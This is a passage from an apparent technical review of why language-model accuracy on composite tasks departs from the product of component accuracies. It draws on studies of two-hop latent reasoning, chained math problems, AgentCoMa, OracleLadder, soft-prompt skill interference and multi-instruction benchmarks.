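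Cascading errors don't lower accuracy on an all-or-nothing task, because the first error already fails the task. Suppose an agent scores 90% on each of two steps alone, and always fails the second after failing the first. It still completes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of its tasks, as the product rule predicts. The cascade lowers accuracy on the second step to 81%, but only by adding errors to tasks that had already failed. These errors would matter if the task gave partial credit, or if the agent could otherwise have recovered from the first error.

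Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, try to prove that correlated errors make success decay faster than the product rule predicts. They start with T steps that each fail with probability ε, and let c be the covariance between the failures of any two steps, which is positive if failures tend to coincide. They correctly show that the number of failed steps then varies more from run to run. From this they conclude that the probability of no failures is at most

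exp(−εT − cT(T − 1)/2)

This does not follow. The average number of failures is still εT, so if some runs have many more failures than average, others must have fewer. In the counterexample, where T is 10, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.09, those other runs have no failures. The formula predicts a success rate of at most 0.6%, but the true rate is 90%.

Their data do not support the conclusion well either. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks of different lengths and treated a long task as roughly four short ones. If successes on the short tasks are independent, accuracy on a long task should then be about short-task accuracy to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B scored 22.2% on long tasks, below its forecast of 33.0%. But when the same calculation is applied to all ten models, eight score above their forecasts, including Mistral 24B, which scored 62.6% against a forecast of 29.5%. The forecast is also only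 a rough guide, because the long tasks are not made of four of the short ones joined together.

Khanal and colleagues also read early failures as a direct sign of correlation between steps. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. But a first subtask has no earlier subtask to depend on, so the more natural reading is that first subtasks are harder in very long tasks, or that the model handles them worse there.

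With three or more components, composite accuracy can fall below the product of the component accuracies even when every pair of components is positively correlated. Suppose three components all fail together on 1.1% of items, and each fails alone on another 8.9%. Each is 90% accurate and every pair has a slight positive correlation, but all three succeed on only 72.2% of items, just below the product of 72.9%. Composite accuracy is guaranteed to be at least the product if each component does at least as well as usual on items where all the earlier ones have succeeded. Shared causes and shared difficulty both meet that condition.

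### The error from multiplying step accuracies

Lin and colleagues use the same comparison to bound the product rule's error. Let pₖ be the accuracy on step k over all runs, and qₖ the accuracy on step k over only those runs in which every earlier step succeeded. By the chain rule, the probability R that all T steps succeed is q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T. Replacing each q with the corresponding p, one step at a time, and adding up the changes gives

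R − p₁p₂…p_T = the sum, for k from 2 to T, of (q₁…qₖ₋₁) × (qₖ − pₖ) × (pₖ₊₁…p_T)

The first and last factors are never more than 1, so the size of the error is at most |q₂ − p₂| + … + |q_T − p_T|. For ten components under Beta(9, 1), every p is 0.9 and the q's rise from q₂ = 10/11 to q₁₀ = 18/19. The bound is 28 percentage points, and the actual error is 12.5 percentage points.

Each difference has an exact form:

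qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the probability that the first k − 1 steps all succeed, and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and success on step k. The last factor grows as error-free runs become rare, so a weak correlation can have a large effect late in a long task. This growth also makes the bound useless there. In Lin and colleagues' example of 20 steps at 90%, a constant correlation of about 0.13 is enough to push the bound past 100 percentage points, the most that any two probabilities can differ.

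The first test used chains of four unrelated questions, with 150 chains per condition and the model Qwen2.5-32B. When the model answered four school mathematics problems in separate conversations, the product of the accuracies was 39.2% and it got all four right 38.0% of the time. When it answered them in one conversation, the figures were 37.2% and 42.0%, with an average correlation of 0.09 between errors. This was the only one of the four conditions with a clear correlation, and it was barely clear. Multiplying the model's stated confidence in each answer produced a far larger error, predicting 84% for the single-conversation chains, twice the true rate.

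Lin and colleagues found stronger dependence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores in which each action changes what the agent faces next. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 games, with up to 50 steps per attempt. A built-in planner computed the shortest remaining route to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it did not lengthen that route. After 20 steps, the product of the step accuracies was 49.0% and the measured rate of error-free play was 62.2%. The difference was 13 points, and the bound was 23. After 50 steps, the two rates were 13.9% and 27.4%, and the bound was 76 points.

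Lin and colleagues could separate the effect of earlier errors from that of hard games because the agent played each game several times. The correlation between a step being correct and all earlier steps being correct was 0.08 over all games and 0.035 between attempts at the same game, so differences in difficulty probably account for a good part of the overall correlation. These figures use a lenient definition of a correct step. Under a stricter definition, which required progress towards the goal, the correlation within games was 0.40. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear correlation under the lenient definition and a correlation of 0.27 under the strict one.

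Both experiments measured step accuracies in the same runs as the overall result, so they test whether step successes are independent but not whether accuracy on isolated skills carries over to the composite task. A forecaster who has only isolated scores could still greatly overestimate the overall accuracy of an agent whose errors cluster in this way.

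## The compositionality gap in two-hop questions

A two-hop question asks about something it describes but does not name. To answer "In what year was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?", a model needs to know that John Boyne wrote the book and that Boyne was born in 1971. Retrieving each fact is a *hop*. The first fact is the *bridge fact*, because it names the person the second fact is about.

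Two-hop questions are among the simplest composite tasks, and a tester can easily ask about each of the two facts separately. Yet models that answer both separate questions correctly often get the combined question wrong when they must answer immediately.

### The gap and the shortfall

Press, Zhang and colleagues named this failure the *compositionality gap* in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The gap is the share of composite questions that a model gets wrong, out of those whose sub-questions it answers correctly on their own. They asked GPT-3 models of several sizes two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopaedic facts. Larger models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but the gap stayed roughly constant. Accuracy improved when the prompt led the model to write out and answer the sub-questions before giving its final answer.

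The gap is easy to confuse with the product shortfall. Suppose a model answers each part correctly 90% of the time and the composite question 60% of the time. If successes on the parts are independent, it knows both facts for 81% of the questions. The shortfall is 81 − 60 = 21 percentage points. The gap is 21/81, or 26%, if the model never answers a composite question correctly without knowing both parts. Under the same assumptions, a weaker model that scores 60% on each part and 26% on the composite has a shortfall of 10 points but a gap of 10/36, or 28%. It is slightly worse at combining facts, and its shortfall is smaller only because it knows both facts for fewer questions.

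Dependence between the parts also changes the gap but not the shortfall. If the first model's errors on the two parts always fell on the same questions, it would answer both parts correctly for 90% of questions. The shortfall would still be 21 points, but the gap would be 30/90, or 33%.

In general,

composite accuracy = K × (1 − gap) + L

where K is the share of questions for which the model gets both parts right alone, and L is the share it answers correctly despite missing a part, perhaps by guessing. The product rule replaces K with the product of the two isolated accuracies and sets the gap and L to zero. Because the gap counts only questions whose parts the model got right, it measures failures of the transfer premise. A forecaster who treats linking the facts as a component in its own right would call them failures of completeness instead.

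### Answering at once or writing out the bridge

A model that can reason in writing may first write "The author is John Boyne", which leaves only a one-hop question about a name in the text. A model that must give the year immediately has to identify the author without writing the name, which researchers call *latent* reasoning.

The product rule's accuracy can depend heavily on whether the model writes out its reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt built questions from familiar facts in unlikely combinations, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right, so the product rule predicts 99.4% for two hops and 98.8% for four. With written reasoning, the model scored 96.8% on questions with two to four hops. Without written reasoning, it did worse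 than the older Opus 4, which scored 31% on two hops and 7% on three. The product rule was therefore off by two or three points with written reasoning, and by more than 68 points on two-hop questions without it.

Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, while the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. The results for Gemini and Opus 4 come from prompts that listed the numbers 1 to 300 after the question, which added no information about the answer but gave the model more tokens to process before it replied. Without the list, Gemini scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Gemini's results are less certain because users cannot switch its reasoning off. Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated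 the scores.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, compared a wider range of models on four tasks, including finding the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion), but did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. Models trained to reason in writing had smaller gaps than other models of the same generation: 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini against 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 against 41% for DeepSeek-V3. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

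A gap of 31% with reasoning looks high next to Opus 4.5's near-perfect score, possibly because the prompts showed ten pairs of inputs and answers, such as a book title and a year, with no explanation of what connected them. The model therefore had to work out the task as well as do it, and "author's birth year" may be harder to infer from examples than "author". Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, also found a clear benefit from written reasoning on multiple-choice questions that mix recall with arithmetic. When models got all four parts right separately, they answered about 60% of the full questions correctly without written reasoning and about 82% with it.

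Averages over tasks hide a more serious problem for forecasters, which is that strong performance on a task's components may not predict success on the composite. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on 18 tasks and found compositionality gaps from 20% to 100%. For this one small model, the share of items in each task on which it got all the hops right did not correlate with the share on which it also got the composite right.

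### Facts in the prompt and longer chains

Models combine facts much more reliably when they can read them in the prompt than when they must recall them. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested 15 open models with written reasoning switched off. Its memory questions, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, used only chains of facts that the model could recall one by one, so every wrong answer counts towards the gap. Large models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly, leaving gaps of 36% to 63%. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, the same models answered every two-hop question correctly.

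Models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a list of connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The three large models could name a neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task involves some searching, because a point reachable in two steps is a wrong answer if it is also a direct neighbour.

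Smaller models can fail on easier material. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used prompts of seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, mostly scored near the 33% expected from guessing. The best reached about 50%, and only when the prompt contained no background text. A developer who tested only models of this size could easily conclude that the ability was missing.

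Accuracy on short chains does not reliably predict accuracy on longer ones. A two-hop question has one link between facts, and a three-hop question has two. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two hops, so multiplying the accuracy of each link gives 0.6², or 36%, on three, close to the 34% that Greenblatt measured. The same calculation gives 22% on four hops, but every model scored at or near chance on those questions. Extrapolation is even less accurate when the facts are in the prompt. Kimi answered 99% of three-hop questions correctly, which works out to 99.5% per link and about 98% on six hops, but Detkov and colleagues measured 81% on four hops, 58% on five and 29% on six.

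Whether one lookup depends on another seems to matter more than the number of lookups. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Opus 4.5 86% of the time, both without written reasoning. A model can look up those two numbers in either order. Accuracy fell to 36% for Gemini 3 Pro and 7% for Opus 4.5 when the question asked which element had that sum as its atomic number, because the last lookup cannot start until the model has the sum.

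### Why known facts may not connect

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates an internal representation of the token, a long list of numbers, and the top layer's output determines the next token. Suppose the middle layers identify the book's author as Boyne, but the model stores Boyne's birth year in lower layers. Those layers have already run, so the model can't use the name to look up the year. If the model writes "John Boyne", the name becomes part of the text and passes through the lower layers, where the model can look up the year.

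If the order of the layers were the only obstacle, models should answer about half of two-hop questions correctly, because facts spread evenly over the layers would be in the right order for half of them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) make this argument in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* and test it with invented facts. They *fine-tuned* (further trained) four existing models on who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but their direct answers to new two-hop questions were no better than chance. When the researchers then trained a Llama 3 model to store the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones, its direct answers were still not clearly better than chance.

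They suspected that the bridge was in the wrong form. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce the word "Hay". Looking up Hay's birthplace requires the representation that the model forms when it reads about Hay, which may be quite different from the one it uses to produce the word.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this idea by fine-tuning three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts. For example, a model learned that a person was now a citizen of Japan and was then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time, and before fine-tuning they had known 86% to 91% of the second facts, such as who Japan's head of state is. The product rule predicts at least 83% accuracy on the two-hop questions. The models answered 30% correctly, compared with 51% to 54% for the original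 versions of the same chains.

Shi then replaced the internal representation of "the person's country" with the one the model forms for the word "Japan". In the Qwen2.5 model, this raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 54%. In separate tests on unmodified models, such a replacement worked in the early and middle layers but failed in the late ones. So the form of the bridge and the layer at which it becomes available both matter. A training method that pushed the bridge towards the right representation gave 62–71% accuracy, higher than the models' accuracy with their own facts.

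Some correct answers may not involve the bridge. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for traces of the intermediate answer inside the small Llama model. When it translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared clearly in the middle layers. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. The model may have learned a direct association between the film and the year. If so, the necessity premise fails, and testing whether the model knows the director is a poor way to predict whether it can give the year.

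### Whether training combined the facts

Two studies from 2026 trained small models from scratch, so the researchers knew exactly which facts had appeared together in the training data. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They trained the models on biographies of everyone and, for one group, also on statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of this group and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the people who had appeared only in biographies.

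With the best mixture of training texts, accuracy on two-hop questions was 76% to 78% for people whose facts had appeared in combination. For everyone else it was 1% to 2% with every mixture tested, even though accuracy on their single facts was at least 82% with the best one. Statements that named the friend did not help on their own. Accuracy improved only when some statements gave the friend's birthday without the name.

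These results may reflect memory more than reasoning. A model trained on "Zinedine's friend was born on 4 May" can link Zinedine to that date without looking up the friend. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations specific to each person. Accuracy on three-hop questions was 1% to 2% even for people in the first group, which supports that interpretation.

The design also leaves open which of the two facts needs to have appeared in combinations. People in the second group had friends and enemies only among themselves, so neither fact in their questions had ever been part of one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the two cases. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities and on 273,600 two-hop combinations. The combinations drew on only 95% of the facts, and the model saw the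 other 5% only alone. The researchers then tested combinations that were all new to the model:

| First fact seen in combinations? | Second fact seen in combinations? | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Partial success | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The second fact evidently matters most. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn. When the model answers a one-hop question, its lower layers already find the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, and they learn to do so only for facts that occurred as second hops in training. The looped model runs the text through the same four layers twice, so the second pass can use whatever the first has stored. It also did fairly well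 on real facts in ordinary language, scoring 74% to 79% when only the second fact had not appeared in a combination in training and 62% to 66% when neither fact had.

This may explain a result that surprised Balesni and colleagues. Their models could not combine two invented facts learned from separate documents, but a Llama model sometimes succeeded when only the first fact was invented. After learning a fictional person's favourite programming language, it named the language's creator or release year about 20% of the time. That was still some 45 points below the product of its accuracies on the first facts (more than 99%) and the second facts (about 65%). The model's original training had probably included many sentences that used facts about programming languages as second hops. The fine-tuning on invented couples had also included two-hop questions, but none about the couples in the test,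 so the models had never seen the birthplaces for those couples used as second hops.

### Forecasts for two-hop questions

The product rule forecasts accuracy well when a strong model can write out the bridge, as Opus 4.5 did. It also works for two-hop questions when a large model's prompt states both facts plainly. It is close to useless when the model answers directly from memory, and better measurements of the components will not help.

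A forecaster can still multiply K by 1 − gap, adding L if the model often succeeds without one of the facts. Measuring the gap requires testing some composite questions, and the result applies only to similar questions. When Greenblatt chose better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The gap also depends on which facts were combined in training, and outsiders usually cannot check this because companies do not publish their training data.

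Forecasts for a single question are even harder. In January 2023 Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning, and proposed two test questions for 2026. The easier one was to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder one was to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time, far above its 36% average on similar questions, while Opus 4.5 was wrong in all 128 attempts.

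Facts added by fine-tuning are likely to lead to two kinds of error. Suppose a firm fine-tunes its invoice agent on the news that a customer has a new parent company, then asks where to send the parent's bills. The agent may correctly name the new parent when asked, yet give the old parent's address. It may also answer with the new parent's name instead of an address. In Shi's experiments, 25% to 56% of the errors after ordinary fine-tuning were of this second kind, in which the model answers with the bridge, such as "Japan" for a question about a head of state. A clerk would notice a company name in the address field, but probably not the wrong company's address. Putting the new fact in the prompt, or having the agent write down the parent's name first, should prevent most errors of both kinds.

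## Composite accuracy below what the components predict

When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy on factual questions came within three points of the product rule's prediction. Written reasoning does not always bring accuracy that close. In several experiments that combine reasoning steps, mostly on older or smaller models, composite accuracy fell below even the lower limit that holds under any dependence between components, so the transfer or completeness premise must have failed.

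### Chained grade-school problems

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) joins pairs of word problems from the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K, using the answer to the first problem as a number in the second. In the first problem of one pair, a third of 27 unicorns are in the Scottish Highlands, two-thirds of those are female, and the task is to find the number of female Scottish unicorns. The answer, 6, is the volume of Peter's locker in cubic inches in the second problem. Peter's locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

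Models attempted 1,200 pairs of problems and also the same problems separately, with the missing number filled in. If a model solves a share S₁ of the first problems and S₂ of the second, the product rule predicts that it will solve S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. The two problems in each pair have unrelated subjects, so the rule's assumption of independence should hold fairly well.

Most models scored below S₁ × S₂, and small models usually fell furthest short. In four model families, the cheaper model fell short by 2 to 12 times as much as the more expensive one, although the two scored similarly on single problems. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was trained specifically for mathematics, solved fewer than 60% of the pairs of grade-school problems, though it solved more than 80% of a set of high-school competition problems.

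The chain rule can divide a shortfall between the two problems. Suppose a model solves 90% of each kind of problem when it appears alone, so the forecast for pairs is 81%. Within the pairs, the model solves 85% of the first problems and, when the first answer is right, 75% of the second ones, so it solves both problems in about 64% of pairs. The first problem accounts for 4.5 points of the shortfall and the second for about 13.

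Hosseini and colleagues found losses on both problems when the second used the answer to the first. Some models did worse on the first problem merely because another followed it, which suggests distraction. Some also failed the second problem after solving the first, even though they only had to insert the number they had found. They did nearly as well as usual on the second problem when it shared a prompt with the first but did not use its answer, so the extra text alone explains little of that loss. Leaked test questions are also an unlikely cause, because most models scored about the same on the altered problems as on the originals.

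Isolated and composite accuracy can even move in opposite directions. Fine-tuning Gemma 2 27B on single GSM8K problems raised accuracy on the pairs during the first 100 training steps. By step 400, pair accuracy had fallen, while accuracy on single problems had kept rising.

### Common sense followed by arithmetic

Each of the 180 test questions in *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires a commonsense choice followed by one arithmetic operation. A typical question lists 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and asks how many items belong in a cabinet for electrical equipment. The commonsense part is to work out which items belong there. In the arithmetic part, the drill, the cords and the leaf blower are already named, and the task is to add them up to get 5.

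The study tested 61 open models, all with written reasoning. On average, the 16 models it describes in most detail got both parts right separately on 80% of questions but answered only 51% of the full questions correctly. The study also tested 45 recruits without special expertise, who got both parts right on 79% of questions and the full question right on 83%. Different people answered the parts and the full questions, which may be why the full questions look slightly easier.

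Llama 3.3 70B had the best composite score of the 61 models, but it answered only 132 of the 180 full questions correctly (73.3%). It answered 169 of the commonsense parts correctly (93.9%) and 173 of the arithmetic parts (96.1%), so the product rule predicts 90.2%. Even if its 11 commonsense errors and 7 arithmetic errors all fell on different questions, they would account for only 18 wrong answers, leaving 162 correct (90.0%).

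The standard error of that score is about three points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 18 errors on the parts all fell on different questions, so the model got both parts right on 162. It failed at least 30 of those as full questions, so its compositionality gap was at least 18.5%. Of the 61 models, 58 scored below their lower limits. The three exceptions have at most 2.4 billion parameters, and they failed the separate parts so often that their limits were below 15%.

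The same 16 models showed almost no such loss on two benchmarks where each question combines steps of the same type. On Bamboogle, a set of two-hop factual questions, they got both parts right on 53% of questions and the full question right on 52%. On MultiArith, which combines two simple arithmetic steps, the difference was less than one percentage point, but models score close to 100% on it, which leaves little room for a gap. Mixing types of reasoning cannot be the only cause of shortfalls, since the chained grade-school problems used only arithmetic.

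Longer questions explain part of the loss. When Alazraki and colleagues added the unneeded numbers to the commonsense part, average accuracy on it fell from 88% to 81%. This 7-point drop is much smaller than the 29-point gap between how often models got both parts right and how often they got the whole question right. Prompting the models to pose and answer their own sub-questions narrowed the gap only to 27 points.

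Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others, but the comparison may be unfair because the study capped every response at 2,048 tokens. OpenThinker2 32B, one of the reasoning models, scored only 62% on the commonsense parts and 15% on the full questions, perhaps because it often ran out of tokens.

Alazraki and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on models from OpenAI and Google, some with only 60 questions. One model scored 94% and 98% on the component tasks but 67% on the composite task. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so these scores are poor predictors of how current systems would perform.

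### Failure with every intermediate answer supplied

In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on 354 mathematics problems, giving them increasing amounts of help with each one. In their method, OracleLadder, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a roadmap of intermediate steps, or milestones, for each problem, with an answer to each milestone. A model attempted the problem eight times with no help, eight times with the roadmap, and eight times with the roadmap and the milestone answers. It also attempted each milestone alone eight times. One correct attempt out of eight counted as a success.

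The researchers sorted the problems that a model could not solve without help into five types. The last column gives the range over six models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters:

| Solves every milestone alone? | Least help that leads to a solution | Type of failure | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Roadmap | Roadmap gap | 7–12% |
| Yes | Roadmap and milestone answers | Milestone-execution gap | 2–7% |
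| Yes | None of the help is enough | Composition gap | 33–48% |
| No | Roadmap, with or without answers | Missing-milestone gap | 2–4% |
| No | None of the help is enough | Capability gap | 6–16% |

The composition gap was the largest category for every model. An AI reviewer judged that 22–29% of these cases were grading errors, such as a correct answer in a form the grading program could not read. Removing those errors cut the category to 24–37% of problems. This correction is rough, because the reviewer flagged only 6 of 20 grading errors the authors had found by hand.

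The result may overstate how often models fail to combine steps they can already do, because the researchers selected problems that showed this pattern. They kept a problem only if an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all eight direct attempts at it and solved every milestone at least once. When they dropped the milestone requirement and tested a related Qwen model on two other collections of mathematics problems, it showed a composition gap on none of 35 problems from one and 1 of 38 from the other. Those problems also had more milestones each, and the model solved only about a third of the milestones when given them separately, so most of its unsolved problems counted as capability gaps.

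One success in eight attempts is also weak evidence of mastery. A model that solves a milestone 25% of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If a problem needs two such milestones and nothing else, the product rule predicts success on about 6% of attempts. At that rate, the model will fail all eight attempts about 60% of the time, even if it has no difficulty combining steps.

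A missing component, unlike unreliable milestones, can explain why a model fails even when it has all the milestone answers. Wang and colleagues withheld the final step, which combines the milestones, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. They also never tested it alone, so a model could pass every milestone test and still be unable to combine them. The roadmaps had other omissions. Two of the authors examined 100 problems that one model had failed at every level of help, and judged that 50 had incomplete roadmaps, 26 had grading errors and 18 were genuine failures of composition.

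Further checks left only one clear case among those 18. The original model was no longer available, so the researchers gave all the milestone answers to another 8-billion-parameter model, which solved 16 of the 18 at least once in eight attempts. Five of the 18 also had faulty reference answers. In the one clear case, the model solved both milestones in all eight attempts but failed the full problem all eight times when given both answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved that problem in 6 of 8 attempts with the same help.

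The label also depends on how finely the roadmap divides the problem. For 39 of the problems, a second AI system wrote roadmaps with about seven testable milestones each instead of about two. Under the original roadmaps, gpt-oss-20b had a composition gap on 12 of these problems. Under the finer ones, none of the 12 kept that label. Eleven became capability gaps because the model still failed the problem at every level of help but now also failed at least one milestone.

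Wang and colleagues ran a small programming trial in which the list of parts was known to be complete, because they accepted a roadmap only if its helper functions and a full program passed their tests. An 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 6.5% of attempts with no help, 41% with the plan, and 89% with the plan and working helper functions. With full help, it solved all ten problems at least once, so the composition gap was zero. Ten problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits the view that incomplete roadmaps explain much of the gap in mathematics.

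### Skills that work only with certain partners

The paired edits in *When Skills Fail to Compose* came from skills that researchers had taught to a model as *soft prompts*. A soft prompt gives the model lists of numbers like those that normally represent tokens, but these lists don't correspond to words. The researchers trained 20 lists for each skill.

They also taught skills that rearrange or change digits. One skill moves the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. Average accuracy on pairs of digit skills was 0.9% to 6.4% when both soft prompts were in one call to the model, and 88% to 100% when the first call's output became the input to a second call. The second call adds both computing time and a written intermediate result, so the comparison does not show which of the two matters.

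Replacing one skill in a pair with an equally good version of the same skill could also sharply reduce the pair's accuracy. On two Qwen models, the researchers trained each digit skill alongside particular partners, and median accuracy on the pairs reached 98.0% and 95.3%. They then replaced each partner with a soft prompt trained separately for the same operation. Every skill and replacement scored at least 90% alone, but median accuracy on the pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The researchers designed this test after seeing earlier results, and it covers only two small models, but it is a direct counterexample to the idea that a component's isolated accuracy is all a forecaster needs to know about it.

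Training to improve accuracy on a combined task could reduce accuracy on its component skills. After the researchers updated one skill's soft prompt with eight examples of the combined task, median accuracy on that skill alone was between 1% and 23%, depending on the model and the training run. Including the skill's original task in the update largely prevented this. Anyone who trains on a combined task should therefore measure accuracy on the components again afterward.

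A model has seen the words in an ordinary prompt in many combinations during training, whereas nothing in a soft prompt's training makes it compatible with unfamiliar soft prompts. The same study also described the record-editing skills in written documents with worked examples. With these documents, a 7-billion-parameter model making edits to different fields scored 3.8 points lower on average in one call than in two. With soft prompts, the difference was 97.8 points. The documents also gave the model more information, so the use of words may not be the only reason for the improvement. The near-total failures with soft prompts are therefore a poor guide to how often written instructions will clash.

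### Explanations and the premises they deny

Distraction violates the transfer premise because surrounding material makes a step harder than it is alone. It clearly affected some models on the first of two chained problems. A forecaster can allow for it by testing each component with realistic distracting material around it. But for Llama 3.3 70B on AgentCoMa, adding the unneeded numbers to the commonsense part lowered accuracy on that part only from 93.9% to 91.7%. That would reduce the lower limit on composite accuracy to 87.8%, still far above the 73.3% the model scored.

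Another explanation is that models have rarely seen certain combinations in training. This explanation also denies that component accuracy transfers to the composite task, since a model may perform a familiar step less well in an unfamiliar setting. Alazraki and colleagues estimated the familiarity of their questions from how well models predicted the least predictable words in them, and the full questions appeared less familiar than their parts. The soft-prompt study also gives some support, since digit skills combined almost perfectly with operations that the model already knew and that had appeared beside them in training.

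Alazraki and colleagues also examined which units inside two small models contributed to the correct answers. The units for the full questions overlapped much more with those for the arithmetic parts than with those for the commonsense parts (39% against 3% in one model). They concluded that the models failed to use their commonsense abilities. This is weak evidence, because the arithmetic part has the same numerical answer as the full question and almost the same wording, so the overlap might look similar in a model that answered everything correctly.

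Composite accuracy can also fall short because the list of components omits the skill of combining them. A model without this skill can do every listed step but cannot choose the right steps, put them in order or use one result in the next. Any such skill must be specific to the kind of task, because Llama 3.3 70B combined steps less successfully in some benchmarks than in others. The number of composite questions it answered correctly was 81% of the number on which it got both parts right in AgentCoMa, but slightly more than 100% in Bamboogle and MultiArith, where it sometimes answered the whole question correctly despite getting a part wrong. A forecaster therefore cannot measure the skill once and multiply by the same figure for every kind of task.

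Interference occurs when one component disrupts another, so that a component's accuracy alone does not carry over to the composite. It is especially awkward for forecasting because a component's accuracy in context varies with its partner, so the pairs have to be tested. The soft-prompt study found strong signs of interference. On two models, the first skill usually stopped working when combined with a second trained skill, but usually still worked when combined with a random block of the same length and similar scale. The researchers found no internal mechanism that explained the failures across models.

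Running the steps in separate calls can help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy recovers, as it did with soft prompts, the listed steps are sufficient and the model has trouble handling them together. But in most real tasks, whoever splits the work into calls also chooses the steps and their order. Separate calls can then raise accuracy by making up for a missing planning skill, as well as by removing distraction and interference.

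### What the wrong answers look like

Many of the wrong answers look reasonable. In the chained problems, models often overlooked a word such as "each" or left out a calculation that "per month" required. They made these mistakes on problems they could solve when each was given separately.

In one AgentCoMa question, a user earns a medal for every sports event with at least 20 active athletes. The user has played two football matches and four basketball games, run one marathon and jogged alone every morning, so the correct answer is three. When asked only to choose the qualifying events, Llama 3.3 70B correctly excluded basketball because a game has ten players. When asked the full question, it treated each basketball session as several matches with enough players in total to qualify, so it added four medals and answered seven.

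Asking a model the same question repeatedly may not expose its error. In the clearest OracleLadder failure, the small model gave an area of 5 or 65/4 in every attempt, while the correct area was 19/4. Supplying intermediate results can also introduce errors. On one problem, the small model followed wrong milestone answers and failed all eight attempts, while gpt-oss-20b identified the contradiction in several attempts and answered correctly in seven of eight.

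Failures with soft prompts were less consistent. About a tenth of the digit outputs showed only the second operation and fewer than 5% only the first, while most matched neither. A simple check might catch such garbled output, but it would probably miss the mistake about the medals, because the final sum, 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, is correct. An invoice agent that failed in the same way would include an item the customer never ordered and then add up the amounts correctly.

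## Many instructions in one prompt

A user might ask for a blog post with exactly two bullet points, at least 400 words and no use of the word "review". If a tester checks only whether a response follows every instruction, the necessity and completeness premises hold by definition. Any error in the product rule's forecast must then come from transfer or independence. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) used this setting to compare the rule with several alternatives on new combinations of instructions.

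### A test on new combinations

Harada and colleagues built two benchmarks. The writing benchmark adds one to ten instructions to each of 216 tasks. These instructions come from 15 types, such as forbidden words, a minimum length or all lowercase letters. The coding benchmark adds one to six style instructions to each of 500 short Python problems. The researchers left out instructions that conflict and some that models rarely follow even when given alone.

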